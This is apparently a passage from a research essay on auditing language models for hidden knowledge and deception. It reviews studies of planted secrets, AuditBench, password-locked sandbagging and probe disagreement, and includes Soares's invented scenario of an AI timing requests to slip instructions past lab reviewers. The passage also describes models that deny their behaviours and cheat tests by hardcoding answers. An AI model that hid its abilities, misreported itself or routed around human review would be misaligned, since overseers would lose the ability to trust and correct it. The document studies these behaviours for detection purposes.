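Smith and colleagues use an example from chess to raise another difficulty. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without representing that kind of move internally, because the search finds each one separately. They doubt that language models work in exactly this way. But if a model's deceptions arose separately like this, its activations might contain the facts behind each lie without any common sign of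 lying that a probe could learn.

### Audits of planted secrets

Researchers can test the argument by giving a model a known secret, training it not to reveal the secret, and seeing whether an auditor can find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- one gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it
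- one followed an encoded instruction, such as an order to reply in Polish, without revealing it
- one gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender

The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. The third model, for example, did far better than the untrained version on questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

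When the prompts were ordinary requests, the auditor usually guessed better if it could also see words or features that the researchers had read from the model's activations. The same readings from the untrained model mostly didn't help, so the tools seem to have detected the secret itself. When the prompts demanded the secret outright, the tools helped less, and they hardly helped at all with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a demand without using its secret, leaving little trace of it in the activations. An inspector should therefore take readings while the model is doing something that depends on the secret.

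The most effective methods prompted the model to reveal its secret in text, without reading its activations. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, with words such as "My secret is". In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. It did much worse on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, although results improved when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

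These methods differ from ordinary questioning because they take the model out of the assistant role, in which it learned to keep the secret. If that is why they work, the training taught the assistant to withhold the secret and left the rest of the model largely unchanged. Secrets that arise over a long and varied training process may be spread more widely through the network and harder to find. The choice of training examples also affects how easy a secret is to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models with the secret word were trained on so few unrelated conversations that their activations were biased towards the secret, which made the tools that read activations look unrealistically good.

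### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

In a harder task, Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams of human auditors investigate the model that secretly aimed to exploit automated judges, without telling them its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

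Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the investigator, so they could repeat each audit 16 times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models often reported these behaviours when asked, until further training taught them not to. Unlike Gemma's denials, their later denials were false reports that the training directly rewarded.

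The investigator could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. The investigator then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right with chat alone, with each of the three best tools, and with the worst tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
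| Chat, and messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers that someone else had begun for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a helper model that wrote many different prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone. The attempt to make models honest backfired because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

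Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. Some models were trained only on examples of unrevealing answers, while others were also trained on confessions marked as bad. Among models in the first group that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models in the second group, the same tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and were then trained on the marked confessions. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models.

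The concealment account predicts this, since stronger pressure on the reports made tools that examine the internals less useful. But the investigator was responsible for some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed the investigator features related to programming contests, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

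Some of the planted behaviours may also have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. The untrained model was Qwen3-14B, so the test seems to cover the smaller versions of the models and may not apply to the results above, which used Llama 3.3 70B.

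### False accusations

Every model in these audits was concealing something, so the audits can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that wasn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both false alarms and missed cases of sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

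A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Probes for deception correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

In the next phase the second team could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved a harmless model too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training was better at removing concealment than at identifying it, which may be enough for a developer who only needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and that error rates from one team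 and a handful of models are not reliable.

### Examples nobody can label

A deception detector must be tested on clear cases of deception and honesty. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has the right cases, because deception depends mainly on whether a model is trying to create a false belief to achieve something, and apparent examples usually have another explanation.

One explanation for behaviour that looks deceptive is reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Its owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to mislead her.

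A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. In one test, the instructions cast the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asked whether there had been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

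A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini probably came to believe it was Qwen, in which case its false answer was sincere.

Planting a secret in a model does not remove these doubts. Training shapes what a model does, so it can learn to deny something by reflex. As it gets better at denying a belief, it becomes harder to confirm that it holds the belief. Cywiński and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing secrets that show in the model's behaviour, for example when it gives advice that suits only women.

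The concealment account requires only that a system hide its states by reflex, so the audits are a fair test of how well tools find states that a model has been trained to hide. They are weaker evidence of how well the tools would work on a model that hides things for a purpose. Tools that detect reflexive concealment may also detect planned concealment, and Smith and colleagues do not rule this out. But developers would need evidence that the tools can do this before pausing a release because of a detector's reading.

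### Deception without a deceptive part

Even a well-tested detector could fail if it looks for deceptive thoughts. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that deception can arise from a combination of thoughts, none of which is deceptive on its own. He imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought of avoiding human review. It notices that long instructions cause delays, but it can't think about the reason, which is that people stop to read them.

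The AI habitually restates difficult problems in a simpler form. It represents the laboratory as a network of points and links, some of which stand for the operators and how carefully they check things, and searches for the fastest route. The answer is to send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, although the AI has never had a thought of the kind it was trained to recognise as deceptive. Developers could extend the training to cover networks like this, but that might damage the AI's ability to plan routes or play strategy games.

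Soares concludes that the real difficulty lies outside the AI, in its situation. If avoiding review would help the AI reach its goals, a good general problem-solver tends to discover this and use it. One remedy is to build an AI that could not advance its goals through deception.

The story is invented, and Soares says its details are unlikely. It is also a stronger objection to deception detectors than to inspection in general. The network represents the operators and how carefully each one checks, so it also represents the plan, consistent with the argument about traces. An inspector who could read the network might ask why a plan for laboratory work depends on who is on duty. But she would have to understand the plan, which is far harder than waiting for a detector to flag deception.

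### What disagreement meant in 2023

When researchers first found that probes were more accurate than models' own answers, some described the models as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions. In one example, when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model gave "yes" a 70% probability, while a probe correctly favoured "no".

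If a model were lying, we would expect the probe to be confident of the truth and the model to be confident of something false. This was rare on two of the three datasets, where disagreements usually arose because one of them was unsure or because each did better on different questions. On the third, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe's were 71.0%. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of confident contradictions on this set, but the probe also made many errors. They called such contradictions "deception" to match earlier work, without claiming that the models intended anything.

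Later work has strengthened the evidence that models contain information they do not report. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a model's activations distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 and the model 0.74. But the classifiers worked poorly on new sets of questions, and a missing connection could produce the same gap without any concealment.

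Training a model to keep a secret can produce confident disagreement between its internals and its reports, a kind of case that was rare in 2023. In some examples from Cywiński and colleagues, the activations strongly indicated that the user was female while the model denied knowing the user's gender. None of these studies shows how often such disagreement occurs in models not trained to keep secrets.

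### Acting without a diagnosis

When a probe and a report disagree, an inspector usually won't know whether the cause is complexity or concealment. Agolli discusses a similar conflict, in which an AI agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. In his invented example, the self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion the agent has kept. A source's good overall record therefore doesn't show whether to believe it when another source disagrees. Rewarding the agent for agreement between the two doesn't help either, because the reward is the same whether the worse source improves or the better one gets worse.

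To find the cause of the disagreement, the inspector could first ask the model about a harmless state of similar complexity. If the model reports that state correctly, complexity is a less likely cause. She could also plant a harmless secret in a copy of the model, train the copy firmly not to reveal it, and count how often her tools find it. This rough detection rate would help her judge how much to trust a reading that finds nothing, although a secret that arose in another way might be harder to find.

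An inspector who mistakes concealment for complexity will put too much trust in readings that show no problem, and may approve a dangerous model. She may also try to help the model describe itself by rewarding reports that match her probe, and so make the probe unreliable. The opposite mistake may lead her to delay a useful model or accuse a harmless one, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors did three times. She may also penalise the model for honestly saying that it doesn't know, which could teach it to invent answers.

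We can compare the two mistakes with a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of concealment, *A* the cost of taking precautions against a harmless model, and *B* the cost of trusting a model that is concealing something. If the precautions work, they cost (1 − *p*)*A* on average and trust costs *pB*, so precautions are better when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

If misplaced trust is 19 times as bad as needless precautions, she should take precautions whenever *p* is above 5%. In the earlier example, she could trust a clean reading from the probe that finds 90% of secrets, because it leaves *p* at 1.2%. A clean reading from the probe that finds 30% leaves *p* at 8%, so she should still take precautions.

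The rule suits precautions she can reverse, such as a delay, a second tool or limits on what the model may do. It does not suit training the model against the probe, which could distort a harmless model's reports and teach a concealing model to hide its secret better.
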